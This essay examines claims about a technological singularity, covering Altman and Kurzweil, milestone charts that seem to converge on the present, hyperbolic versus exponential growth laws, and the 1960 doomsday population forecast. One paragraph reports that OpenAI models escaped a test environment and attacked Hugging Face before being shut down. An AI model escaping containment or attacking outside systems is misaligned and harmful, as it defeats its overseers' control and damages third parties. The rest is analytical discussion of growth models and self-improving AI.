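Altman gives reasons to expect AI progress to continue, but they don't show that nobody could stop it. He argues that the hardest scientific insights are already behind the field, that researchers can use AI to speed up AI research, and that profits from AI pay for more computing. Marcus replies that people can still shut the systems down if they want to. Kurzweil and Vinge use the horizon metaphor to mean that the future beyond it is hidden. Altman can't mean that, because he describes that future. He expects that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

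Altman's explanation of why the change feels mild is more convincing. He says that "wonders become routine", so people who are amazed that AI can write a good paragraph soon wonder when it will write a good novel. If people judge each advance against what they have recently got used to, steady exponential growth will feel much the same every year. The effects on their lives can still have thresholds, such as losing a job, and people will remember the date when that happens. Altman himself expects whole classes of jobs to disappear.

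A smooth curve can also lead to harm, as the epidemic's did. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply to Altman's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to reassure readers when, by default, things would not be fine.

In July 2026, Altman went further and said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that he said this days after OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that Elon Musk made the same claim on X. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, saying that the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. He would expect a singularity to include AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself.

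Kurzweil expects the change to look like a break only from people's present, limited perspective. Quiroz-Gutierrez therefore overstates the difference in contrasting an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's version with Altman's gradual transformation. The Romanian news agency Mediafax likewise reports in *„Profetul” singularității* that Kurzweil expects no overnight change and believes people have already taken the first steps. He told Fortune in *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) that putting language into machines was already a way for people to expand who they are. The real difference is that only Kurzweil attaches a number to the transition.

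Others have proposed more definite thresholds. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays* (2026), the futurist John Smart chose 5 February 2026, when OpenAI announced that a version of its GPT-5.3-Codex model had helped debug its own training. He calls this recursive self-improvement. Riemer and Peter use a stricter definition from Vinge, which requires machines to exceed human intelligence and also improve themselves so fast that people can't predict or control the result. They argue that today's models fail both conditions, because a model can't change itself while running and people start every round of training.

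People have to start each round, which counts against Smart's date. It matters less that a running model can't change itself, because machines could improve from one generation to the next by designing better machines, as in I. J. Good's argument.

| Source | What would count | When |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Not defined | Already under way |
| Smart | AI contributes to its own design | 5 February 2026 |
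| Riemer and Peter | AI exceeds people and improves itself beyond their control | Not yet |
| Marcus | AI far exceeds any person at all intellectual work | Not this decade |
| Kurzweil | People expand their intelligence millions of times | 2045 |

These dates differ mostly because they are for different thresholds. Someone could consistently accept both Smart's date for AI that helps with its own design and Kurzweil's date for merging with machines. Marcus doubts that later generations will call any one moment the singularity, since intelligence has many dimensions and AI has advanced further on some than on others.

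Altman's claim is the hardest to test. If every new ability counts as a sign that the singularity has arrived, someone could have said it had arrived in 2023 and could say so again in 2030. This is a form of Kelly's objection. Kurzweil's claim is easier to test, because by 2045 people should be able to check whether anyone has joined a brain to a computer and what the combination can do.

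## The chart of milestones that seems to converge on the present

Kurzweil's 2005 book also has a chart on which history seems to speed up towards the present. It shows the time between major events, from the first life on Earth to the personal computer. Kelly criticised this chart as well as the exponential curves.

### What the chart plots

Kurzweil titled the chart "Countdown to Singularity". Each point represents an event. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one on the list. Both axes have log scales. The events include the first life, the Cambrian explosion (when most of the main animal body plans appeared), mammals, primates, stone tools, writing and the wheel, printing, the Industrial Revolution and the personal computer.

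The points fall close to a straight line that descends towards the present. If an event happened $\tau$ years ago and the next one came $\Delta$ years later, the line has roughly the form

$$\Delta = c\,\tau$$

where $c$ is a fixed fraction. Suppose $c$ is a half. The next event after one four billion years ago then came two billion years later, and the next event after one a hundred years ago came fifty years later. Each gap uses up half the time that was left before the present.

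A companion chart combines 15 lists of milestones, and its points scatter around a similar line. Kurzweil took the data from Modis.

### Extending the line to the present

The points on the Countdown chart stop about thirty years short of the present. In September 2005, Kevin Drum of the Washington Monthly extended the line to the present and concluded that the singularity should be "right on our doorstep", not forty years away.

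A log scale has no zero, so the present isn't on the chart. Equal steps to the right go from a hundred years ago to ten years, one year and about five weeks ago. If $c$ is a half, the extended line puts milestones six months apart a year ago and twelve hours apart yesterday, with infinitely many of them before now. Nobody has observed world-changing events that often, so either the pattern has broken down or Drum shouldn't have extended the line.

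Kurzweil told Drum by email that extending a log-log plot isn't valid. When Kelly repeated Drum's point in 2006, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He said a forecaster may extend a line only if time is on an ordinary scale, the growing quantity is on a log scale, and the methods that sustain the growth aren't about to run out. He wrote that the milestone charts show only that biological and technological evolution have accelerated. For forecasting he recommended another chart in the book, which has an ordinary time axis and uses a log scale for the number of years a paradigm shift or the adoption of a technology takes.

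He is right about the geometry, because a line of this kind always ends at the date the chart counts back from, so its end can't be a prediction. But then the chart doesn't support 2045 or any other date, although Kurzweil called it a countdown.

Redrawing the milestones as he recommends wouldn't turn them into a forecast either. They would form a straight line on that kind of chart only if the gap between events had the same halving time throughout. On Modis's list, the gap was halving about every 1,900 years after the invention of writing and about every 95 years after the Industrial Revolution.

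### What Franklin would have drawn

On The Technium, Kelly extended Drum's point, arguing that the chart would have looked the same at almost any time. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, Kelly wrote, it would have shown a singularity happening then. Franklin died in 1790, and a reprint of the essay in Veneer Magazine changes the date to "the 1700s".

Kelly treats this as part of his argument about exponential growth, but the line on this chart isn't exponential, so the claim about Franklin needs a separate test.

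The slope depends on which events are on the list. The log scales alone don't create it. If milestones came once a century, every gap would be 100 years and the line would be flat, no matter when someone drew the chart.

Suppose milestones happened 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years before 2000. The table shows how the first five would look to someone in 2000 and to someone in 1800.

| Year of milestone | Years to the next | Age in 2000 | Gap as a share of age | Age in 1800 | Gap as a share of age |
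|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 50% | 1,400 | 57% |
| 1200 | 400 | 800 | 50% | 600 | 67% |
| 1600 | 200 | 400 | 50% | 200 | 100% |
| 1800 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 0 | Not yet known |
| 1900 | 50 | 100 | 50% | Still to come | Not yet known |

In 2000 the gap is always half the event's age, so the line is straight. In 1800 the share rises as the events get more recent, so the line bends. An event $\tau$ years before 1800 is $\tau + 200$ years before 2000, which makes the gap

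$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tau + 200)$$

As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, the gap levels off at 100 years instead of vanishing.

Franklin would have seen gaps of 800, 400 and 200 years between these dates. If he expected the gaps to keep halving, the next ones would be 100, 50, 25 and so on, which add up to 200 years, so he would have predicted a singularity in 2000 rather than 1800.

Modis's list gives a similar result. It has three milestones in the century up to 2000 but only one, the Industrial Revolution, in the century up to 1800. A chart ending in 1800 would show the distant past much as a chart ending in 2000 does, because two hundred years make no visible difference to the age of the first mammals. The charts would differ at the recent end, which is the part that seems to point to the present.

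Kelly's claim therefore fails if Franklin has to use today's milestones, but he would have had to choose his own, and with those the claim could still hold.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber imagines historians in 1525 who list the start of printing in Europe (around 1444), the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would converge in 1540. The example shows how easily a few well-known events can form such a pattern. It isn't evidence that anyone in 1525 expected convergence, because Schmidhuber invented the historians and picked their events with hindsight.

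### How people choose milestones

Schmidhuber also made a list, which converges on 2040. It starts about 40,000 years before that date, or 2⁹ lifetimes of 80 years, when modern humans began to spread from Africa. The bow and arrow comes 2⁸ lifetimes before 2040, agriculture 2⁷ and writing 2⁶. The interval keeps halving down to the personal computer and the World Wide Web, half a lifetime before 2040. He estimates that the dates are accurate to about 10 per cent.

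He then warns readers not to trust the list too much. He was born in 1963 and would like to see the convergence, so he may have noticed the patterns that suit him and ignored the others. He suspects a similar bias in the historians Kurzweil relies on, who are all contemporary.

Schmidhuber's shorter history of computing shows how much the pattern depends on which events are chosen. He counts the first mechanical calculator (1623), Charles Babbage's plans for a programmable computer (the 1830s), the theory and first working models of such computers (the 1930s) and the Web (1990). The gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years, so he expected the next radical change by 2015. To get this pattern he had to treat the transistor as incremental progress, whereas Modis counts it among the 28 great milestones since the Big Bang. People can usually find a breakthrough in whichever decade they search, so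 counting deep learning as the predicted change would be weak evidence for the pattern.

Schmidhuber suggests that memory might explain such lists. People and societies may give equal space to stretches of the past that double in length the further back they go. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much space as the period from four to eight. A list compiled this way has the same number of milestones in each stretch, so the gaps between milestones double with each stretch further back. Such a list makes a straight line on the Countdown chart. If memory works like this, Kelly is right about Franklin, because the line's position depends on when the list is compiled.

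The biologist PZ Myers made a related objection to the biological part of the chart. Kurzweil plots mammals, primates and humans as successive innovations, but Myers pointed out that cows have similar divisions in their ancestry. A chart could go from mammals to hoofed mammals, ruminants, the cattle family and cattle, and its steps would also get shorter towards the present. Kurzweil's gaps shrink partly because he follows a single line of descent and names ever smaller groups. This doesn't explain the short gaps in the last few thousand years, where the milestones are human inventions such as writing and printing.

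Another critic, blogging at World of Weird Things, asks in *ray kurzweil’s exponential mythology* (2009) why the chart includes arrows and personal computers but not planes, nuclear weapons or spaceflight. Adding them would crowd the recent end even more and bend the line downward, so these omissions don't exaggerate the acceleration. But to keep the line straight, the compiler has to leave out many recent events that seem important now, and can judge how many only by whether the line stays straight.

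### Kurzweil's fifteen lists

Combining many people's lists should reduce the effect of any one person's choices. Modis collected 302 milestones from 15 timelines, sorted them into periods that get longer further back in time, and took the dates where milestones clustered. This gave him 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

Modis himself says that the data are weak. Only 12 of the 15 timelines were independent. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied one without dates, so Modis added them, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar gave dates for the whole range. Modis also found that one of Kurzweil's 15 "independent" lists was the average of 13 of the others.

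Even fully independent lists would share a problem, because their authors all looked back from about the same time. Modis's method adds to this problem by grouping ancient events more broadly than recent ones. His milestone for 430 million years ago combines the Cambrian explosion with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which appeared over more than 200 million years. But he puts radio and cars in one milestone, and DNA and the transistor in another fifty years later.

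Counting his 28 milestones by age shows how evenly he spread them. Each range in the table includes its lower limit.

| Years before 2000 | Milestones | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion or more | 2 | Big Bang |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 3 | Origin of life |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 | Cambrian explosion |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 | First primates |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 | First stone tools |
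| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 | Control of fire |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 | Rock art |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | Writing |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 | Industrial Revolution |
| 10 to 100 | 1 | DNA and the transistor |
| Under 10 | 1 | Internet |

From ten billion years ago to a hundred years ago, each tenfold stretch of time has about three milestones, whether it lasts nine billion years or nine hundred. If the milestones were evenly spaced on a log scale, three to a stretch, the gap between each milestone and the next would be 54 per cent of the earlier one's age. The average on Modis's list is 53 per cent.

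The number of milestones in each tenfold stretch of time hardly matters. With one per stretch, the gap between a milestone and the next would be 90 per cent of the earlier one's age, and with ten it would be 21 per cent. On a chart that covers ten factors of ten, the line would be equally straight either way and would move by less than one factor of ten. Almost any list that spreads its milestones about evenly across these stretches will therefore seem to converge on the present.

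A real acceleration could produce the same even spread, so the table can't show whether memory is the cause. Modis argues that the world really has changed faster and faster, but in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter he asks whether the acceleration might be only perceived. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on his list, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He concluded that fading memory would be enough to explain the pattern.

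Old histories would be a better test of the chart than additional modern lists. If the line appears because people remember recent events better, the milestones in a history written in 1800 should converge on about 1800. If the acceleration is real, they should converge much later.

Another way to avoid the problem is to measure something instead of choosing events. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, estimated the amount of working, non-repeated DNA in several major groups of organisms and plotted it against the date when each group appeared. The amount doubled about every 376 million years, making a roughly straight line on a log scale with an ordinary time axis. Exponential growth like this doesn't converge on any date.

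Their measure also has problems. The line reaches a single unit of DNA about 9.7 billion years ago if it is extended backwards, long before the Earth formed. Sharov and Gordon conclude that life is older than the Earth, but growth may have been faster at first. They also mention evidence that it was slightly faster than exponential. Still, their result shows that a history of life can have a steady growth rate even when the milestones on a list seem to come faster and faster towards the present.

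### Dates fitted to the milestones

The line on Kurzweil's chart converges on the present because he measured time from the present. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar who builds mathematical models of history, instead looked for the date that best fits Kurzweil's milestones. He also analysed a series of 20 events, from the origin of life to modern times, that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled separately.

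If $\rho$ is the number of milestones per year in year $t$, then the two fitted formulas, as given by Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, are

$$\rho = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t} \quad \text{(Kurzweil)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1.886}{2027 - t} \quad \text{(Panov)}$$

These formulas describe hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The gap between milestones is $1/\rho$, so the first formula gives the same line as the Countdown chart, with $c$ at about 0.49 and time measured back from 2029 instead of from the present.

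*The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (Korotayev 2017, slides) gives an R² of 0.9989 for Kurzweil's series, which is a very close fit. But a list with about three milestones in each of ten orders of magnitude would fit nearly as well, whatever the reason for the even spread.

The date itself depends on only a few events. Moving the zero point from 2000 to 2029 changes the age of an event 10,000 years ago by 0.3 per cent, so the older milestones fit any date in this century equally well. Only the recent gaps can decide between dates, and they disagree. Suppose one puts each of the last four gaps on Modis's list into the first formula and solves for the date of the singularity:

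| Gap on Modis's list | Length | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance to Industrial Revolution | 316 years | 2110 |
| Industrial Revolution to modern physics | 123 years | 2030 |
| Modern physics to DNA and the transistor | 50 years | 2003 |
| DNA and the transistor to the internet | 45 years | 2042 |

The date also depends on the method. Korotayev's slides show an earlier result for Panov's series that puts the singularity in 2004, 23 years before the date from Korotayev's formula. Bellina and colleagues consider a reliable date almost impossible to estimate, because the statistical errors are large and the last observation can change the result a great deal.

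The dates 2027 and 2029 are close, which is some evidence that the compilers saw the same pattern. But the pattern may still depend on who compiled it, since Panov and Modis both published in the early 2000s and would have had the same view of recent history.

The selection problem still affects the fitted dates, although the line converges nearly thirty years later than the memory explanation seems to predict. Memory alone should make it converge on about 2000, when Modis's timelines end, but people also tend to wait before they call an event historic. Modis's list has only two milestones from the century after 1900, where his usual spacing would give about six. Missing recent events make the last gaps longer, which pushes the fitted date into the future. By the same reasoning, a list made in 1800 might have converged a few decades after 1800.

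Bellina and colleagues offer a reason to think the acceleration could be real. In their model, new things come from combining existing ones, so every addition increases the number of possible combinations. If $M$ is the number of milestones so far, the rate at which new ones appear is proportional to $(1+\alpha)^M$, where $\alpha$ sets how readily combinations succeed. Each milestone therefore multiplies the rate by $1+\alpha$, which produces formulas like Korotayev's. The mechanism is plausible, but they tested it by fitting $\alpha$ to the same two lists, so their result can't show that the lists are fair samples of history.

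Korotayev treats 2029, when the trend would make change infinitely fast, as a sign of an approaching slowdown. Bellina and colleagues count him among those who think that growth must slow down before it reaches such a date. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, which draws on his work, compares the milestones with world population, whose growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s. On this reading, the late 2020s are special because the acceleration ends around then, which is almost the opposite of Kurzweil's forecast.

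Bellina and colleagues doubt that the formula can predict a slowdown either. It doesn't include resource shortages or any other limit, so the date when it goes to infinity has no connection to when real limits take effect. They also point out that the infinity appears only if the model treats time as continuous. When they run it in separate time steps, growth is explosive but finite at every step.

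Adding up the formula's rate from 2000 to October 2026 gives about five new milestones, with almost one a year expected by now. An exponential curve that Modis fitted to the same data also predicted five, in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, counts none comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. His S-curve puts the next one in 2033.

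Modis's count depends on judgement, as the lists themselves do. A later historian may well add recent AI, but the series would still be four milestones short. Kurzweil's supporters also can't easily claim that the missing milestones will only become visible later, because several of the older lists included the internet within a few years of its spread.

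## Growth faster than exponential, and dates built into a curve

Kelly's argument covers only exponential growth. Some quantities grow faster, and on certain faster curves one date stands out because the curve goes to infinity there. In an online discussion of Kelly's essay from The Technium, one reader called the exponential a straw man for this reason. They argued that economic growth has sped up over history, or at least jumped to a higher rate with farming and again with industry, and that growth in mathematical models of the singularity is also faster than exponential.

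Not every faster curve has a date built into it, however, and the kind Kurzweil chose does not.

### Three growth laws

A growth law gives the speed at which a quantity rises at each level. If $A$ is the level, $t$ is time and $k$ is a constant, then three simple laws are

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = kA\log A, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = kA^2$$

Dividing each law by $A$ gives the growth rate. Under $kA$ the rate is always $k$, so growth is exponential. Under $kA\log A$ the rate rises by the same amount each time $A$ becomes ten times larger, so growth is double exponential. Under $kA^2$ the rate doubles whenever $A$ doubles, so growth is hyperbolic.

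Suppose all three start at 10 and grow at first by 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously. (With logarithms to base 10, this means setting $k$ to 0.1 in the first two laws and 0.01 in the last.)

| Year | $kA$ | $kA\log A$ | $kA^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 16 | 17 | 20 |
| 8 | 22 | 26 | 50 |
| 9 | 25 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 27 | 35 | Infinite |
| 50 | 1,484 | 590 million | |
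| 100 | 220,000 | 9 × 10⁷⁶ | |

After five years, the three curves are still close enough that noisy data could hide the difference. The hyperbola goes to infinity in year 10. The double exponential reaches a 77-digit number after a century, but it stays finite in every year.

The doubling times explain why. On the exponential, every doubling takes 6.9 years. On the hyperbola, the quantity takes five years to go from 10 to 20, two and a half to reach 40, and one and a quarter to reach 80. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years. The double exponential's doublings also get shorter, but not quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. The quantity takes 16 years to go from 10 to its square, 100, another 16 to reach 10,000, and another 16 to reach 100 million. Every squaring takes 16 years, so the quantity is still finite at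 every date.

A hyperbola ends on the same date for every observer, whereas the knee of an exponential moves with the observer. When growth follows $kA^2$, the time left is 1 divided by the current growth rate. Someone in year 5 would measure growth of 20 per cent a year and calculate that five years remain. Someone in year 8 would measure 50 per cent and calculate that two remain. Both get year 10, whatever units they use. A log scale doesn't remove the end date, because the logarithm of $A$ also goes to infinity then.

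The double exponential has no such landmark. Its growth rate is different every year, so two stretches of it don't look identical. But on a log scale it is an ordinary exponential curve, with a knee that moves as the chart is extended, so switching to a log scale doesn't avoid Kelly's objection.

### The condition for reaching infinity

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general test. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, wanted to know what would happen if AI systems did the work of designing better AI systems. He writes the growth law as $dA/dt = f(A)$, where $f$ can be any function that stays above zero. Climbing a small step $dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$, so climbing from the starting level $A_0$ to infinity takes

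$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If this total is finite, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. If it isn't, the curve never does. Stopping the sum at a level $A$ gives these times for the three laws, with natural logarithms:

$$\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{A}{A_0}, \qquad \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{\ln A}{\ln A_0}, \qquad \frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{1}{A_0} - \frac{1}{A}\right)$$

As $A$ grows, the last expression approaches $1/(kA_0)$, which is ten years in the example. The other two grow without bound, though the middle one grows very slowly. In the example, the double exponential reaches $10^{100}$ after 106 years and $10^{10{,}000}$ after 212.

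Growth at a rate of $A\log A$ falls just short of reaching infinity at a finite date. Growth at a rate of $A^{1.001}$ or $A(\log A)^2$ does reach it. Ord describes one way to get $A\log A$. If $A$ is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of $A$ because they learn a little from each other's work, their combined output is $A\log A$. If they duplicated slightly more effort, or if new ideas were slightly harder to find, growth would no longer follow $A\log A$.

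Ord later found that Kurzweil had made the same argument. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil preferred $kA\log A$ to laws with a power greater than one because it avoids infinity. He thought it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". This fits the double exponential he had fitted to computing power in 2001. But the shape of such a curve doesn't single out a date, so to answer Kelly he has to rely on the level the curve reaches.

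A curve with a built-in date would still be useful even if nothing physical can become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models expects an actual infinity. They expect the model to fit for a while, perhaps while capability rises by many factors of ten, and to fail at some point before $t^*$. On this reading, the growth law must change by $t^*$ and could change long before it.

The deadline is also very sensitive to the power of $A$. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, supposes that people improve AI at a steady exponential pace until it matches them, after which AI takes over its own design and growth follows $kA^2$. He uses processor speed, doubling every 18 months, as a crude stand-in for intelligence, and assumes that people start 100 times ahead. AI then catches up in ten years and goes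 to infinity 2.2 years later. More generally, if $r$ is the growth rate at the takeover and $n$ is the power of $A$, the time left is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{(n-1)\,r}$$

With Kendiukhov's growth rate and a power of 1.5 instead of 2, AI would need 4.3 years. With 1.1 it would need 22 years, and with 1.01 more than two centuries. He offers his numbers only as an illustration, but the calculation shows that to get a date from this kind of curve, a forecaster has to know how AI's ability to improve AI will depend on how capable it already is, in systems nobody has built yet.

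### How long each round of improvement takes

All these equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, developers use each system to help build the next, which can't contribute until it is finished. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and his main result is about what happens when a model includes it.

Take the hyperbolic law from the table, but let each improvement take effect only at the end of the year. The rule is then

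$$A_{\text{next}} = A + \frac{A^2}{100}$$

The quantity grows from 10 to 11, then to 12.2, and reaches 61 in year 10, when the continuous version becomes infinite. It is about 162,000 in year 15, and by year 20 it has 105 digits. This growth is faster than any exponential, but the quantity never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite steps always gives a finite result, whether each step takes a year, a month or a second.

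To reach infinity by a certain date, the loop must run infinitely many times before that date. The trips around the loop must therefore get shorter quickly enough that their times add up to a finite total. If the trips take 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, all of them together take two years. If they take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner has to cover infinitely many ever shorter distances.

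If the loop shortens fast enough, almost any improvement per trip produces a singularity. Adding 1 to $A$ each time is enough, and so is adding 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, because these also add up without limit. No improvement is enough if the loop shortens too slowly. Ord gives the example of a system that multiplies its ability by $2^A$ on each trip while the trips shorten as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. It grows at a rate that is hard even to write down, but it has no singularity.

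The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a model in 1985 that does meet the condition. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AI researchers running on those computers do all the work of improving them. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that takes six months, and computer speed goes to infinity after four years.

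Ord doubts that real loops can shorten like this. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that surrounds it, but these cover only a small part of what makes a system better. He expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the rest stays the same. Each loop probably has a minimum time that faster thinking can't shorten.

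If so, and if each trip around the loop multiplies ability by a constant factor, Ord expects growth to start as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the loop gets shorter and the growth rate rises. When the loop can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as the systems approach some limit. On a log scale, this is a straight line, an upward bend, a steeper straight line and a plateau. Kelly's argument holds on either straight line but fails at the bend, which stays in the same years however one draws the chart. The bend would mark a period rather than a single day.

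### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast based on a hyperbola came in November 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot predicted in *Science* that the human population would go to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

Their reasoning began with fruit flies. Flies in a bottle compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate in more ways and invent more, so it may overcome its surroundings better and grow faster. They assumed that the growth rate rises with some power of the population, $N$, and fitted the resulting formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

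$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

The exponent, 0.99, is almost 1, so this is nearly the same hyperbola as in the table above. The year 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the choice of a day was not serious. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes that the chosen day, Friday the thirteenth, was also von Foerster's birthday, and cites a suggestion that the date was a joke.

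The formula matched the estimates with a typical error of about 7 per cent. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls it extremely accurate for the years from 1 to 1958. Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated what earlier rulers could have predicted from the evidence of their time. Charlemagne would have got the date right to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If they were right, the predictions would have got closer to a fixed date, as they should when the date is built into the curve. Kelly's Franklin would expect the singularity in his own lifetime, whereas Napoleon, using this formula, would have expected it more than two centuries after his death.

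The date was less certain than the margin of error suggests. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the formula on a chart that includes later data, and points out that a date of around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the power is 1.17. Nobody counted the world's population in the year 1, and more than one hyperbola can fit the ancient figures. The formula also fails when extended far enough back, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

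The forecast still did well for three decades. The next table compares the formula with standard estimates. Each estimate is for the start of the year, except the last, which is for the autumn.

| Year | Formula, billions | Estimate, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

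The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". But a bibliography kept by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up article titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* finds that population was still slightly ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), says it began falling behind in about 1993. The exact year it fell behind depends on whose population estimates one uses.

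Someone watching the slope of the population curve on a log scale could have seen the trend break in the 1970s, although the number of people seemed on course with the forecast until the 1990s. According to IBTimes UK, the growth rate peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, only three years after the forecast. The formula predicted about 1.6 per cent for that year and didn't reach 2.3 per cent until 1984. So in the 1960s the population grew faster than predicted and built up a lead. The growth rate then fell while the formula's kept rising, but the lead took thirty years to disappear.

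The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right" (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026).

Birth rates fell as contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took jobs, and more families moved to cities. Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family, and thought this would take some kind of social control. By 2026 the global birth rate was slightly less than half its 1960 level, mostly because families had chosen to have fewer children.

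In the week of the predicted doomsday, the world had about 8.3 billion people. The formula predicted about 60 trillion for the day before, or roughly two square metres of land per person. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports a United Nations forecast that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The US Census Bureau projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092, according to Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026).

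Even without smaller families, the formula had to fail, for the reason Ord gives. Its doubling time is about half the time left, so from the middle of 2025 the population would have had to double in less than nine months. Demographers objected in the 1960s that this is shorter than a pregnancy. The limit applies much earlier, because human generation time is the age at which people have children, which is measured in decades. Better medicine and farming can speed up growth for a while by keeping more children alive, but generation time can't shrink towards zero.

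The date built into the curve was thus, at best, the latest time by which population growth had to change course. It changed course 63 years earlier, and nothing in the curve's shape up to 1958 showed that this was about to happen.

### Whether the economy followed a hyperbola

Economists have fitted similar curves to longer periods. Ord summarises a 1993 study by Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Kremer's explanation resembles von Foerster's. More people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and population and technology together grow hyperbolically even if neither would do so alone.

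The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of separate exponentials. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he describes a world economy that doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. In his account, growth never becomes infinite. It might jump to a faster mode again, but the curve doesn't show when.

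It is hard to tell from ancient data whether growth followed a smooth hyperbola or switched from one exponential to a faster one, because a few estimates scattered over thousands of years may fit both equally well. Foresight Institute points out that such a switch looks like faster-than-exponential growth while it is happening.

David Roodman, an economic modeller, allowed for some of the uncertainty by adding random shocks to a hyperbolic model. He fitted it to about 12,000 years of world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), and his middle estimate of when output would become infinite was 2047. That is close to Kurzweil's date, but it comes from different data and a different kind of curve, and Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally. Growth in recent decades has also been slower than such a hyperbola implies.

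If a date is really built into a curve, it should not change as new data come in. Von Foerster's calculation about Charlemagne and Napoleon suggested that the date had held steady up to 1960. Since then, fits of this kind have given 2027 for population, 2029 for Kurzweil's milestones and 2047 for output. These fits measure different things, so their dates need not agree exactly. But if a forecaster refits a hyperbola every few decades to growth that is no longer accelerating, the predicted date will keep moving later, which is much the situation Kelly describes.

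In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander treats hyperbolic growth as a real trend and asks why it stopped. He argues that technology used to lead to more people, who produced more technology, until population growth slowed and broke the loop. The machines of the Industrial Revolution partly made up for this, but they couldn't do research. Alexander suggests that AI might restore the loop, because money could then buy more researchers without the wait for children to grow up. The introduction to the essay on the SSC Podcast (2019) describes it as very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

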